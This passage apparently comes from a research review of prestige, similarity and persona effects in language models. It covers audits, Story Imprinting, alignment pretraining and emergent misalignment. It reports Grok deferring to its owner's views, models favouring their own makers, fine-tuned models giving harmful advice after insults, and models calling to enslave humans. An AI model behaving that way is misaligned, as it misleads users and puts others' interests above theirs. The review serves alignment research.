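*Whose Facts Win?* tested 13 open models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, buildings and organizations, such as two birth dates for the same person. Each prompt gave both versions and asked which was right. The researchers measured how much the model's probability for each answer changed when they credited each version to an invented source. If a model gives one birth date a probability of 50 percent without sources, and 60 percent when a government registry supports it and a social media user supports the other, its preference for the government source is 10 percentage points.

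Overall, the models ranked governments first and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All of them tended to favor newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. Academic titles made little difference.

The government's top ranking is weak evidence of a preference for prestige, because a civil registry is a reliable source for birth dates whether or not anyone admires it. Follower counts are closer to a measure of prestige, since they show how many people pay attention to a source, but a model could also treat them as a sign of accuracy.

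The ranking reversed when the prompt contained the social media user's version twice and the government's once. Every model preferred the repeated version, and the average preference shifted by 30 points, even though both copies came from the same user and no additional source supported the claim. When the researchers named two users above a single copy, the models still preferred the government's version, and the shift was only 6 points. The models therefore responded more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it. Telling them to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking. Repetition in a prompt doesn't work the same way as repetition in training data, but here too status had less influence than frequency.

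*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on choices between items with the same content but different source labels, using the names of real news outlets, journals and online shops. Larger models had stronger preferences. The preferences also depended on the subject, with models choosing the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time for medical papers and 19 percent of the time for computer vision papers. People's use of prestige is similarly tied to the field where it was earned.

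Khan and colleagues also had models choose among real articles on 3,855 news events. Swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models picked, and telling the models not to favor any source had little effect. To test whether frequency could explain the preferences, the researchers counted how often each outlet's name appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten training datasets. Fox News ranked low despite a high count, and CNN and the BBC ranked high despite low counts, so simple association doesn't explain the ranking. However, the counts don't distinguish praise from criticism.

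The origin of these preferences is still unknown. Some may come from post-training, since two models that different developers fine-tuned from the same base model had markedly different preferences.

### Universities, journals and peer review

Researchers audit this kind of bias by submitting the same application or paper many times and changing only who it is from. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) asked four models to score candidates from 0 to 10 in 30 scenarios covering scholarships, research jobs, business loans, health research grants and public policy proposals. They ran three experiments with 1,440 responses each.

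| Experiment | Comparison | Difference in score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MIT against the University of Guayaquil, Ecuador | +0.297 | 0.175 to 0.422 |
| 1 | Arabic against Anglo name | +0.094 | −0.015 to 0.204 |
| 2 | High- against low-prestige university | +0.185 | 0.093 to 0.275 |
| 2 | University in the US against one in Latin America | +0.126 | 0.037 to 0.218 |
| 3 | *Nature* against an obscure journal | +1.937 | 1.811 to 2.062 |
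| 3 | MIT against the University of Guayaquil | +0.341 | 0.184 to 0.504 |

The second experiment was meant to separate the effect of prestige from that of country. It compared MIT and Framingham State University in the United States with the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), which is prestigious, and Guayaquil, which is not. MIT candidates averaged 7.76, and the other three universities were close together at 7.53 for UNAM, 7.47 for Framingham State and 7.45 for Guayaquil. The gap between UNAM and Framingham State could be due to chance. A bonus for MIT would explain these results about as well as a general preference for prestige.

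The prestige effect was largest for business loans, at 0.278 points, and Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache consider it unjustified there. It was also statistically significant for research jobs and policy proposals. The estimates for scholarships and health grants were too imprecise to rule out an effect of zero.

The journal effect was nearly six times as large as the university effect in the same experiment, but it came from an extreme contrast between *Nature*, one of the world's best-known journals, and an obscure journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits. Publishing in *Nature* is also an achievement of the candidate's, so it is a more reasonable basis for a higher score than a university's name.

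In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited peer review by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They replaced the real authors on ten published papers with invented ones from Harvard, Stanford or a less prestigious public university in Massachusetts or California. The model gave 402,500 responses, acting as an editor and as a specialist reviewer. Papers attributed to the less prestigious universities received quality scores about 1.0 percent lower from the editor and 0.6 percent lower from the reviewer. The reviewer recommended rejecting 7.2 percent of them, compared with a baseline of 6.7 percent, but this difference was only just statistically significant.

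Other audits suggest that more than one model has this preference. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), which used over 1,000 economics papers, three of four models gave considerably higher ratings when the author was from the London School of Economics. Papers with randomly chosen authors were rated no higher than anonymous ones.

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) found that all nine models tested favored highly ranked universities when reviewing 252 machine-learning papers, though most comparisons ended in a tie. For accepted papers, Ministral 8B gave the higher rating to the highly ranked university in 4.3 percent of comparisons and to the lower-ranked one in 1.5 percent. When the researchers replaced each rating with an average of all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, the figures rose to 68.6 and 26.6 percent.

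Macharla Vasu and colleagues describe this as a much stronger hidden bias, but the finer ratings mostly broke ties. Excluding ties, the highly ranked university won 74 percent of comparisons under the ordinary ratings and 72 percent under the finer ones. The finer ratings do show the preference in many more cases than the final scores do, though it may be very small in each.

### Whether prestige is evidence of quality

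These preferences might be sensible, because a famous laboratory may have better equipment or more careful staff. Howell and colleagues accept that affiliation can be informative in this way in real life, but reply that the manuscripts in their audit were identical, so affiliation added no information about the work. They also reject the idea that the model was saving space for stronger papers, because it judged each manuscript separately and had no limit on how many it could accept.

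The first reply is weaker than it looks because, although the researchers knew that the manuscripts were identical, the model saw one version at a time and couldn't check the data or laboratory work behind it. Suppose a reader would give a paper 80 out of 100 on its text alone, and believes that papers from one university average 70 and those from another average 60. If the reader gives the text 95 percent of the weight and the university's average 5 percent, the paper scores 79.5 if it comes from the first university and 79.0 if it comes from the second. The difference is 0.6 percent, the same as the reviewer's penalty in the audit.

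Such a reader would still make mistakes if their beliefs about the universities were false, and some evidence suggests that models' beliefs are false. Howell and colleagues had a related model, GPT-4.1 nano, write 8,000 CVs for the invented authors. It gave tenure, a permanent post, far more often to those at the prestigious universities, although tenure in the United States is more common at institutions that do less research.

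Models could have a prestige bias even if prestige is informative, since in the human theory learners use prestige because it usually tracks skill. But the audits used the names of real universities, so a model could have scored a Harvard paper higher just because it treated a Harvard affiliation as a sign of better work, whatever other people think of Harvard.

### Status among interacting models

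Barkett's experiments, in which a model labeled junior deferred more than an identical one labeled senior, used no real names. The effect depended on explicitly putting one partner in charge. In a pilot that described the partners' credentials and expertise without doing this, the gap in deference was only 6 points, which could have been due to chance. The gap grew to 35 points after Barkett rewrote the prompts to assign ranks and specify whose judgment took precedence.

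Barkett concludes that the models were mainly following instructions about authority, which would make the effect closer to dominance than to prestige.

When the two models differed in ability, calling the stronger one senior cut its deference rate from 76 to 37 percent. Calling the weaker one senior had no such effect. Barkett suggests this is because models implicitly sense their relative ability, and labels can't override that sense. But without labels, the stronger model deferred as often as the weaker one. The weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, may simply be insensitive to status labels, since it deferred in 74 to 78 percent of trials whatever status the prompt gave it.

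### Grok and Elon Musk

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. In *Grok*, the programmer Willison (2025) describes asking it which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and requesting a one-word answer. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched his posts on X, the social network he owns. Its written reasoning included the point that his views could provide context "given his influence", and it answered "Israel".

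Fame alone doesn't explain Grok's apparent deference to Musk. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides, though Musk was equally famous in both cases. In another user's test, Grok looked for its own past statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". These were single runs, and the same question can produce different results at different times.

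Willison found nothing about Musk in Grok's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. He guessed that Grok consulted Musk's views when asked for its own opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave a similar explanation a few days later. It said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but identified xAI as its developer and searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI changed the system prompt to require independent analysis. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that the company was also working to fix the underlying model.

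If this explanation is right, Grok only needed to identify Musk as xAI's owner and could then look up his opinions, without having learned them from its training text. A little-known owner with a public account might have had the same influence.

An experiment on other models supports the role of identity. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match names with positive and negative words. When they told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, 98 percent of its answers favored its maker, OpenAI, over Google. When they told it that it was Google's Gemini, the figure fell to 10 percent. Models even favored an invented company, Ramp AI, when told that it had trained them. This preference can't have come from prestige, because the company doesn't exist.

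Reputation did seem to matter for chief executives. GPT-4o favored Google's Sundar Pichai over OpenAI's Sam Altman under both identities, but Altman's share of the favorable answers was 38 percent when the model was told it was ChatGPT and 9 percent when it was told it was Gemini. Lehr and colleagues attribute the underlying ranking of executives to how well known they are, but Altman is also very well known, and critical coverage of him could also explain the ranking.

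Some newer models still respond more favorably to news about their own makers than to news about other companies. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and scored how favorable the responses were. Their measure of partiality is 0 if a model treats its maker like any other company, and 1 if it is as favorable as possible to its maker and as unfavorable as possible to the rest. The estimates were 0.148 for xAI's models, 0.082 for DeepSeek's, 0.047 for Anthropic's and 0.036 for OpenAI's. The study found no clear evidence of partiality in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. Google and Meta are among the most powerful companies, so a maker's power doesn't predict how partial its models are.

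One of the stories was a blog post about Grok's searches for Musk's opinions. When asked whether the post was a reason to behave differently toward xAI, Grok 4.3 advised against any change and called the episode "a transient reasoning quirk". Finke and Casper's experiment doesn't reveal why models do this. Developers may have trained them to protect the company, either deliberately or by accident, such as by including employees' writing in the training data. The models may also have developed the tendency on their own. At each of the four companies with a significant effect, the newest model was the least partial, though newer models may also be better at recognizing a test.

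## Resemblance to the Assistant, and the elite-university experiments

Models respond to status in a prompt, but that doesn't show whether training on the conduct of high-status people makes the Assistant behave like them. The closest test so far is *Story Imprinting* (September 2026), which fine-tuned chat models on short stories about people and then checked whose habits the Assistant had picked up. In one experiment, two groups of characters differed only in the name of their university, and the Assistant copied the characters from elite universities more.

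The researchers suspect that this apparent prestige bias arises because models represent the Assistant as similar to someone from an elite university. Their other experiments suggest that the Assistant mainly copies characters who resemble it.

### Learning habits from stories

A language model wrote each story by first producing a dialogue between two people, usually one asking for advice and one giving it, and then adding narration. The researchers turned every story into a training example in which a user asks for a story and the Assistant writes it. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and tested both in ordinary chats unrelated to stories.

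The Assistant picked up habits even when few stories contained them. In one experiment, 100 of 6,000 stories featured a helper who starts giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. After training on these stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9 percent of conversations with insults.

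The Assistant also picked up preferences that the characters never stated. In another set of stories, helpers gave good advice about both spreadsheets and emotional problems, but their body language suggested that they liked one task and disliked the other. Kimi later chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 66 percent of the time if the helpers had seemed to like spreadsheets, and 16 percent of the time if they had seemed to dislike them. The preference extended to logic puzzles, which were not in the stories. This result is relevant to behavioral norms because reports of what a government did often leave the reader to infer the norm behind it.

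### The affinity effect

To find out which characters the Assistant copies, the researchers gave each type of character a tracer, an arbitrary quirk that is easy to recognize later. In one comparison, 4,000 stories featured helpful, polite characters and 4,000 featured dismissive ones. In half the stories of each type, the other person forbids something, such as editing a draft. The helpful characters respond by bringing up bees, and the dismissive ones crows. The researchers also trained models with the animals swapped and averaged the results.

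When a user forbade something in a later chat, Kimi used the helpful characters' tracer about 50 percent of the time and the dismissive characters' tracer about 10 percent. The researchers call this the affinity effect, meaning that a persona takes on quirks more from characters who resemble it than from other characters.

The helpful characters also had more influence than each of four other rivals. The gap was smallest, at about 30 percent against 20, when the rivals were polite people asking for help. Another rival was a saboteur who sounded like a friendly expert, much as the helpful character did, but gave dangerous advice. The model must therefore have been sensitive to the quality of the advice as well as its tone.

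The effect reversed when the researchers changed the model's persona. When a system prompt made the same trained model dismissive, it mostly used the dismissive characters' tracer, and a sarcastic persona favored the sarcastic characters' tracer. Saboteur and peer prompts had weaker effects, mostly suppressing the helpful characters' tracer. The model had therefore learned both habits, and its persona affected which one appeared. A simple association between the word "don't" and an animal can't explain this, because the user forbade something in both cases.

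In another experiment, the rival helper was sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended every reply with a sentence in French. The researchers wrote system prompts that added these features to the Assistant one at a time. Once the Assistant had two of them, the rival's tracer became more common than the ordinary helper's, which almost disappeared once the Assistant had all three.

The affinity effect doesn't require post-training. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, a base model, directly on the text of the stories. They prompted it with sample dialogues featuring either a helpful assistant or Fred, a grumpy man who would rather be watching TV. The helpful assistant favored the helpful characters' tracer against all five rivals. Fred favored the tracers of the dismissive and sarcastic characters, although he still copied the helpful character more than he copied the peer or the person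 seeking help.

All of this is evidence of a similarity bias. The stories gave the dismissive characters no special standing, so admiration from others does not explain why a dismissive persona copies them.

### Characters from elite universities

The researchers then looked for less obvious ways in which the Assistant might resemble certain people. They generated stories about helpers, with a placeholder for a university's name. Details such as a branded sweatshirt, a mug or a diploma linked the helper to the university, which otherwise played no part in the story. Once the stories were finished, the researchers replaced the placeholder with a name from one of two lists of 19 universities. The elite list included Harvard, MIT, Oxford and ETH Zurich, and the other included Wichita State, the University of Toledo and Middle Tennessee State. Adding the names last prevented the model that wrote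 the stories from changing other details to fit, such as making MIT graduates richer.

In these stories, the person seeking help eventually says they are confused, and the helper starts making comparisons to otters or octopuses. There were two datasets of 7,216 stories each, with elite universities in half of the stories. The second dataset swapped the animals between the elite characters and the others. GPT-4.1 later used the elite characters' animal in 49.6 percent of conversations and the other characters' animal in 21.7 percent, counting only conversations where the animal came up in several replies.

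This experiment meets most of the conditions for a fair test of prestige. It used equal numbers of matching stories, swapped the tracers, and held test conversations about everyday matters such as planning a barbecue. Its main shortcoming is that it used real university names.

Another experiment used moral views instead of animals. One character argued either that protecting future generations should be among our highest priorities or that people alive today should come first. In one dataset the elite characters took the future-focused side, in another the present-focused side, and in a third the researchers assigned universities at random. They then asked the trained models open questions about moral priorities and had them choose between pairs of invented charities. The table gives the percentage of future-focused answers to the questions and the average probability of choosing the future-focused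 charity.

| Training stories | GPT-4.1, questions (%) | GPT-4.1, charities (%) | Kimi, questions (%) | Kimi, charities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 16.3 | 23.3 | 13.1 |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5 | 69.2 | 61.3 | 63.4 |
| Elite characters future-focused | 54.8 | 71.8 | 84.2 | 81.8 |
| Elite characters present-focused | 21.1 | 44.8 | 61.8 | 68.5 |

The model was more future-focused in every column when the elite characters were future-focused. The datasets contained the same stories with different university names, so the names must have caused the difference. This result is the more relevant one to behavioral norms, since the views were about what people ought to do.

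The changes from the random baseline are less consistent. When elite characters defended the present-focused view, Kimi was no more present-focused than when the universities were random, and its choice of charities was slightly more future-focused. Training on the arguments sometimes had a larger effect than the universities did. GPT-4.1's probability of choosing the future-focused charity rose from 16 to 69 percent after training on stories with random universities, while swapping the universities changed it by 27 points.

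### How large and how reliable the effect is

For the animal tracers, dividing 49.6 by 21.7 gives a $k$ of about 2.3, as if each story about an elite character counted as much as 2.3 stories about the others. If elite characters appeared in 30 percent of the stories, they would have about as much influence as the characters in the other 70 percent.

That figure is only illustrative, because the formula for $k$ assumes that the model shows exactly one of two behaviors, whereas a conversation could include both animals or neither. The formula for swapped labels would give 1.9 from the same two rates.

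The swapped-label formula suits the moral views better, because the trained models almost always took a side. GPT-4.1's odds of giving a future-focused answer were 1.21 when the elite characters were future-focused and 0.27 when they were present-focused, so

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{1.21}{0.27}} \approx 2.1$$

The value of $k$ is 1.8 for GPT-4.1's charity choices, 1.8 for Kimi on the questions, and 1.4 for Kimi on the charities. None of these values identifies the cause. The same division gives a $k$ of 5 for the helpful and dismissive characters, which reflects resemblance to the Assistant rather than status.

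The gap between elite and other characters also varied greatly between versions of the experiment. The researchers tried two other pairs of animals, one with a different trigger, and compared stories of about 1,000 words with stories of about 570. The table gives the elite characters' lead in percentage points.

| Tracers | Shorter stories | Longer stories |
|---|---|---|
| Otters and octopuses | 22 | 28 |
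| Dolphins and elephants | 25 | 3 |
| Bees and crows | 14 | 6 |

The elite characters led in all six versions, so the overall pattern is probably not due to chance. But the lead ranged from 3 to 28 points, and the researchers don't explain why. The longer stories mentioned the university about five times on average and the shorter ones about three times, so extra mentions did not reliably strengthen the effect. Both numbers are high for such short texts. Ordinary writing may mention someone's university once or not at all, and a single mention could have a much smaller effect.

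Results for Kimi depended on the training settings. With a low learning rate (a small adjustment at each training step), it used the elite characters' tracer in 44.7 percent of conversations and the other tracer in 13.0 percent. Three passes through a smaller dataset gave 65.1 and 22.7 percent. With a learning rate five times as high and larger batches, there was no clear difference (26.5 and 23.3 percent). The main comparison of helpful and dismissive characters used that same higher learning rate and larger batches and still found a large gap, so a university's name is probably a weaker cue than a character's behavior.

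The fine-tuning data also consisted entirely of stories written for the experiment. Mixing in text resembling pretraining data weakened the base model's copying of rival characters, whereas simpler habits persisted when ordinary chat data was mixed in. The researchers did not report a version of the university experiment with other data mixed in, so it is unclear how much a mention of Yale would matter among trillions of tokens of other text.

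### Resemblance or prestige

Either prestige bias or similarity bias could produce these results. A model might copy people from Yale because others admire Yale, or because it represents the Assistant as the kind of person who goes there.

The researchers' main argument against prestige is Slocum and colleagues' finding that credible names made little difference, but the sources in that study never disagreed. The study also tested whether models believe factual claims, whereas comparing things to otters is a habit. A model could pick up the habits of someone in a Yale sweatshirt without giving Yale's claims any extra credence.

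The same point counts against explaining the animal results by trust in sources. Trust might explain why a model adopts a professor's moral views, but not why it talks about octopuses. If both results have a single cause, it is probably something other than trust.

Resemblance to the Assistant is the explanation that best fits the wider set of experiments, but applying it to universities is partly circular. The Assistant was already known to be more like a helpful person than a dismissive one, and the experiment confirmed that it copies the helpful person more. But the researchers inferred that the Assistant is more like a Harvard graduate than a Wichita State graduate only from the copying, so the copying can't also be evidence that resemblance caused it.

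They offer two possible reasons for such a resemblance. The Assistant is an expert in many technical subjects, which may make it similar to people from elite universities by coincidence. Or a model might perform better in post-training if it represents the Assistant as such a person. They also report that ChatGPT, when asked in September 2026 where it would have gone to university, often answered "MIT". This is some independent evidence of a self-image, but people asked the same hypothetical question might also name a university they admire.

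A better check would measure resemblance without using copying. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed a method in *The Assistant Axis* that could do this. They prompted three open models to play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester or a ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in each. For each role, they averaged the model's internal activity over its answers to get a list of numbers that locates the role in a space of characters. They then found the direction along which the roles differed most.

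In all three models, that direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to ones much like the Assistant. The models' default persona was close to the Assistant-like end, near roles such as consultant, reviewer and evaluator, and was also similar to a generalist in all three models. A similar direction exists before post-training. When Lu and colleagues pushed two base models toward the Assistant's end of it, the models more often said they had supportive or professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and less often said they had a religious or spiritual purpose.

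This fits the idea that the Assistant resembles educated professionals, but it doesn't show a resemblance to graduates of elite universities in particular, since graduates of Wichita State work as consultants too. Status does not seem to define the direction, because the prophet was among the roles farthest from the Assistant in one of the models, and a prophet may have many devoted admirers. Lu and colleagues did not compare people of different status in the same job, such as a celebrated consultant and an obscure one. They warn that a single direction probably misses some of what a model represents about the Assistant, and that none of their three models was a frontier model. Researchers could use their method to check whether characters from elite universities are closer to the Assistant than otherwise identical characters from other universities.

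Prestige bias remains a plausible explanation. Human learners are thought to copy many of an admired person's habits, including useless ones, and talking about otters is useless. *Story Imprinting* also mentions preliminary experiments in which social status seemed to affect whom the Assistant copies, but gives no details. However, the stories were not designed to show anyone admiring the helpers or deferring to them. The university's name is a first-order cue, and it is unrelated to planning a trip or cooking dinner. People give only weak weight to prestige from another field, so a model that copied a graduate's cooking habits because of a diploma would have a broader prestige bias than people usually show.

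Familiarity could also play a part. The stories gave both groups equal space, but pretraining text mentions Harvard far more often than the University of Toledo. A model may more easily learn to associate a new habit with a familiar name. A follow-up experiment could test this by including universities famous for something other than scholarship, such as a college notorious for defrauding its students. If familiarity is the cause, the Assistant should copy people from that college too.

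### Experiments that would separate them

Prestige bias and similarity bias would lead a low-status persona to copy opposite kinds of people. A beginner with a prestige bias would copy an admired expert, while one with a similarity bias would copy other beginners.

The researchers could use the models they already trained on the university stories to test whether resemblance or prestige is the cause. A system prompt could make the Assistant play a graduate of a little-known regional college, just as earlier prompts made it dismissive. This persona should favor the tracer of the characters from non-elite universities if resemblance is the cause, but still favor the elite characters' tracer if prestige is. The prompt shouldn't name a university from the stories, because the name alone might trigger the habit associated with it. The researchers would also have to check that the prompt had changed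 the persona, since some of their earlier prompts had only weak effects.

New stories could vary resemblance and prestige independently by including characters who are helpful and admired, helpful and ignored, dismissive and admired, or dismissive and ignored. The stories would use invented employers and show admiration through other people's behavior, as in the proposed test with the council and the visiting engineers. Suppose the Assistant later used these characters' tracers in 42, 30, 14 and 10 percent of conversations, respectively. Admiration would then have multiplied the rate by 1.4 whether or not the character was helpful, while helpfulness would have tripled it.

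Even this design does not fully rule out resemblance to the Assistant as the explanation. Millions of people choose to ask the Assistant for advice, so a model may represent it as someone people look up to. An admired character would then resemble the Assistant more than an ignored one. Combining the two experiments would address this problem. If a persona that nobody looks up to still copied the admired characters more than the ignored ones, resemblance would probably not be the reason.

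Such a result would still concern individuals. No experiment in *Story Imprinting* used a government, firm or other organization as a character, and it isn't obvious how much an organization can resemble the Assistant. A ministry that patiently answers citizens' questions might resemble it more than one that sues its contractors.

### Text about AI characters

Stories about other AIs might influence the Assistant especially strongly because it is an AI too. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of text about AIs by pretraining four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs face high-stakes decisions. The AIs choose the harmful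 action in one version's documents and the good action in the other's.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in thousands of invented situations. The model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45 percent of the time. Removing text about AI lowered the rate to 31 percent. Adding documents about harmful AIs raised it to 51 percent, and adding documents about good AIs lowered it to 9 percent. On a separate set of questions that had no matching synthetic documents, the documents about good AIs still reduced harmful choices from 40 to 6 percent, but those about harmful AIs had no effect.

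Some of the difference remained after post-training. When a prompt also asked the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the version trained on ordinary text. But the version trained on bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to correct in post-training.

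These experiments show that text about one kind of character can affect a persona of the same kind, even at pretraining scale. They don't show that resemblance is necessary, because no model was trained on equivalent documents about people. In preliminary experiments for *Story Imprinting*, the Assistant did not pick up habits significantly more from AI characters than from human ones. A character's helpfulness may matter more than whether it is an AI. Tice and colleagues also did not vary how admired the AIs in their documents were, so their results don't support any conclusion about prestige.

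Later training may remove much of the effect. In a March 2026 follow-up, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI researchers trained versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on about 230,000 of the same synthetic documents. They then trained them to reason through tasks in mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training. On the questions that Tice and colleagues had written, the model trained on documents about good AIs still did better than the one trained on documents about bad AIs, but by a smaller margin. The two had similar scores on most of the more varied chat tests. On tests in which the model acted with tools, neither differed significantly on average from a model trained without the documents.

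In the chat tests, models trained on either kind of document scored at least as well as models trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that exposure to the topic may matter more than what the AIs in the documents did. This is a reason for caution about the university experiments, which tested the models right after training them on the stories. A real model is trained on text about people from Yale during pretraining and then gets much more training, which could weaken any habits it picked up from them.

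### Strain on the persona selection model

According to the persona selection model, training on a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would have given it. In most of the *Story Imprinting* experiments, the reply was a story the user had requested. Almost any helpful assistant would have written one, so these examples provide little evidence about the Assistant's character. The Assistant nevertheless took on the habits of people in the stories, including bad habits that conflict with its usual character.

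The tracers are also hard to explain. Pretraining text is unlikely to contain a recognizable type of person who mentions bees whenever someone forbids something, and post-training can't select a character that the model has never learned to simulate.

The researchers describe what happens in terms of the model's internal state. Let $L_T(x)$ be that state just after the trigger $T$ appears in a text $x$, and let $B$ be the quirk that follows. Training on stories teaches the model the pattern

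$$L_T(\text{story}) \to B$$

The more similar $L_T(\text{chat})$ is to $L_T(\text{story})$, the more the model shows the quirk in a later chat. A helpful character and the Assistant put the model in similar states, so the habit carries over. A system prompt that makes the Assistant dismissive changes $L_T(\text{chat})$, which explains why the other tracer then appears. But the researchers don't specify how to measure this similarity, so their account is better at explaining past results than at predicting which character in a new pair will have more influence.

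A modest change to the persona selection model might be enough. Fine-tuning could teach the model something new about a type of character, such as that helpful people talk about bees, as well as select among characters the model already knows. The Assistant would then talk about bees because it belongs to that type. Marks and colleagues already accept that statements about an AI assistant in training documents can change how a model plays that assistant. The stories extend this to documents about people who only resemble the assistant.

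Other evidence supports the original idea more directly. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. Training on the documents alone hardly changed the models' behavior. But when the researchers then fine-tuned the models only to explain science like a rubber duck, the models also began urging users to let their friendships fade. Across three characters and two models, the second habit appeared in 23 to 93 percent of replies to relevant questions. Models that had not been trained on the documents never showed it.

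We would expect this if training on one habit selects a character who has it, along with the rest of that character's behavior. Training on a similar habit that the documents did not mention, such as explaining science like Mickey Mouse, brought out the second habit in at most 10 percent of replies. The effect also passed between characters. When additional documents described another character who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky, training on the rubber-duck style led the model to recommend whisky as well, although no document mentioned both the style and whisky.

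A model could therefore learn how a powerful institution behaves without this showing in the Assistant's behavior. Suppose a model's training data describes a government that writes in stiff official prose and takes its contractors to court. If a developer later fine-tuned the Assistant to write in that style, it might also start recommending lawsuits. Hahm and colleagues tested only invented characters, so whether this happens with real institutions is unknown. If it does, testing the Assistant's advice before the fine-tuning would miss the government's influence.

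## Emergent misalignment and the documents behind it

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can cause broad harmful behavior, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user then said they needed money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting money.

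Nobody chooses which wrongdoer an emergently misaligned model will resemble, so its behavior may reveal which characters it imitates by default. A model with a strong prestige bias should imitate wrongdoers whom people admire, while a model unaffected by status should be no more likely to imitate a corrupt minister than a corrupt clerk.

### The original experiment

Betley, Tan and colleagues found the effect by accident and described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each followed by a reply containing a security flaw. The model's output then included calls to enslave humans and malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. They measured this by asking the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and having another model grade the replies.

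Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four models with the same data. They asked eight of the questions 30 times each and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100, where 100 is fully aligned. As a control, they trained other copies of each model on secure code.

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
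|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered every model's score. Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so part of their decline comes from fine-tuning in general. The wrongdoer in the insecure-code data is the Assistant, which has no stated rank.

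Other researchers have since produced the effect with harmful medical, legal and financial advice, and even with unpopular tastes in art and music.

### Admired figures and atrocity figures

Data that looks harmless can also change a model's persona in unexpected ways. Researchers call this weird generalization, as when archaic bird names led a model to answer like a Victorian. Biographical facts can have a similar effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave a model up to 32 first-person facts about a historical person without naming the person. The more facts they gave, the more often the model took on that person's identity.

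They also tested whether a model that plays someone comes to share that person's beliefs. They studied ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five generic characters from the same periods. For each one, they wrote false statements that the person would have accepted, such as Darwin's belief that an invisible aether carries light. They used a truth probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to measure whether the model represented these statements as true. On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

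Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers made it identify as the person 98 percent of the time, but raised the probe's score for the false beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged on one of those beliefs, the model stood by it 14 percent of the time. A more thorough kind of character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model then stood by challenged beliefs 62 percent of the time.

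An emergently misaligned version of the same model, trained on bad medical advice, changed more. The probe's score for false statements about historical evils rose by 0.28. Of all the categories tested, the score rose most for statements that denied atrocities or endorsed prominent people who had committed them.

A model can therefore speak as an admired scientist without adopting the scientist's beliefs, and can start to represent praise of hated figures as true after training on text about medicine. This fits poorly with a strong prestige bias. But the two kinds of training differed in much more than the status of the people involved. The atrocity figures were also all prominent, so the study can't show whether a famous dictator has more influence than an obscure camp guard. Comparing the ten real figures with the five generic ones would test whether fame matters, but the main results average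 over both groups.

### The persona account and its causal test

According to the persona selection model, training on insecure code is evidence that the Assistant is a character who would write such code, and such characters tend to do other harmful things too. Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o's internals for signs of such a character.

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder breaks down a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in that activity, and researchers work out what it represents by reading the texts that activate it most. Using 44 test prompts, Wang and colleagues found the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning on bad advice.

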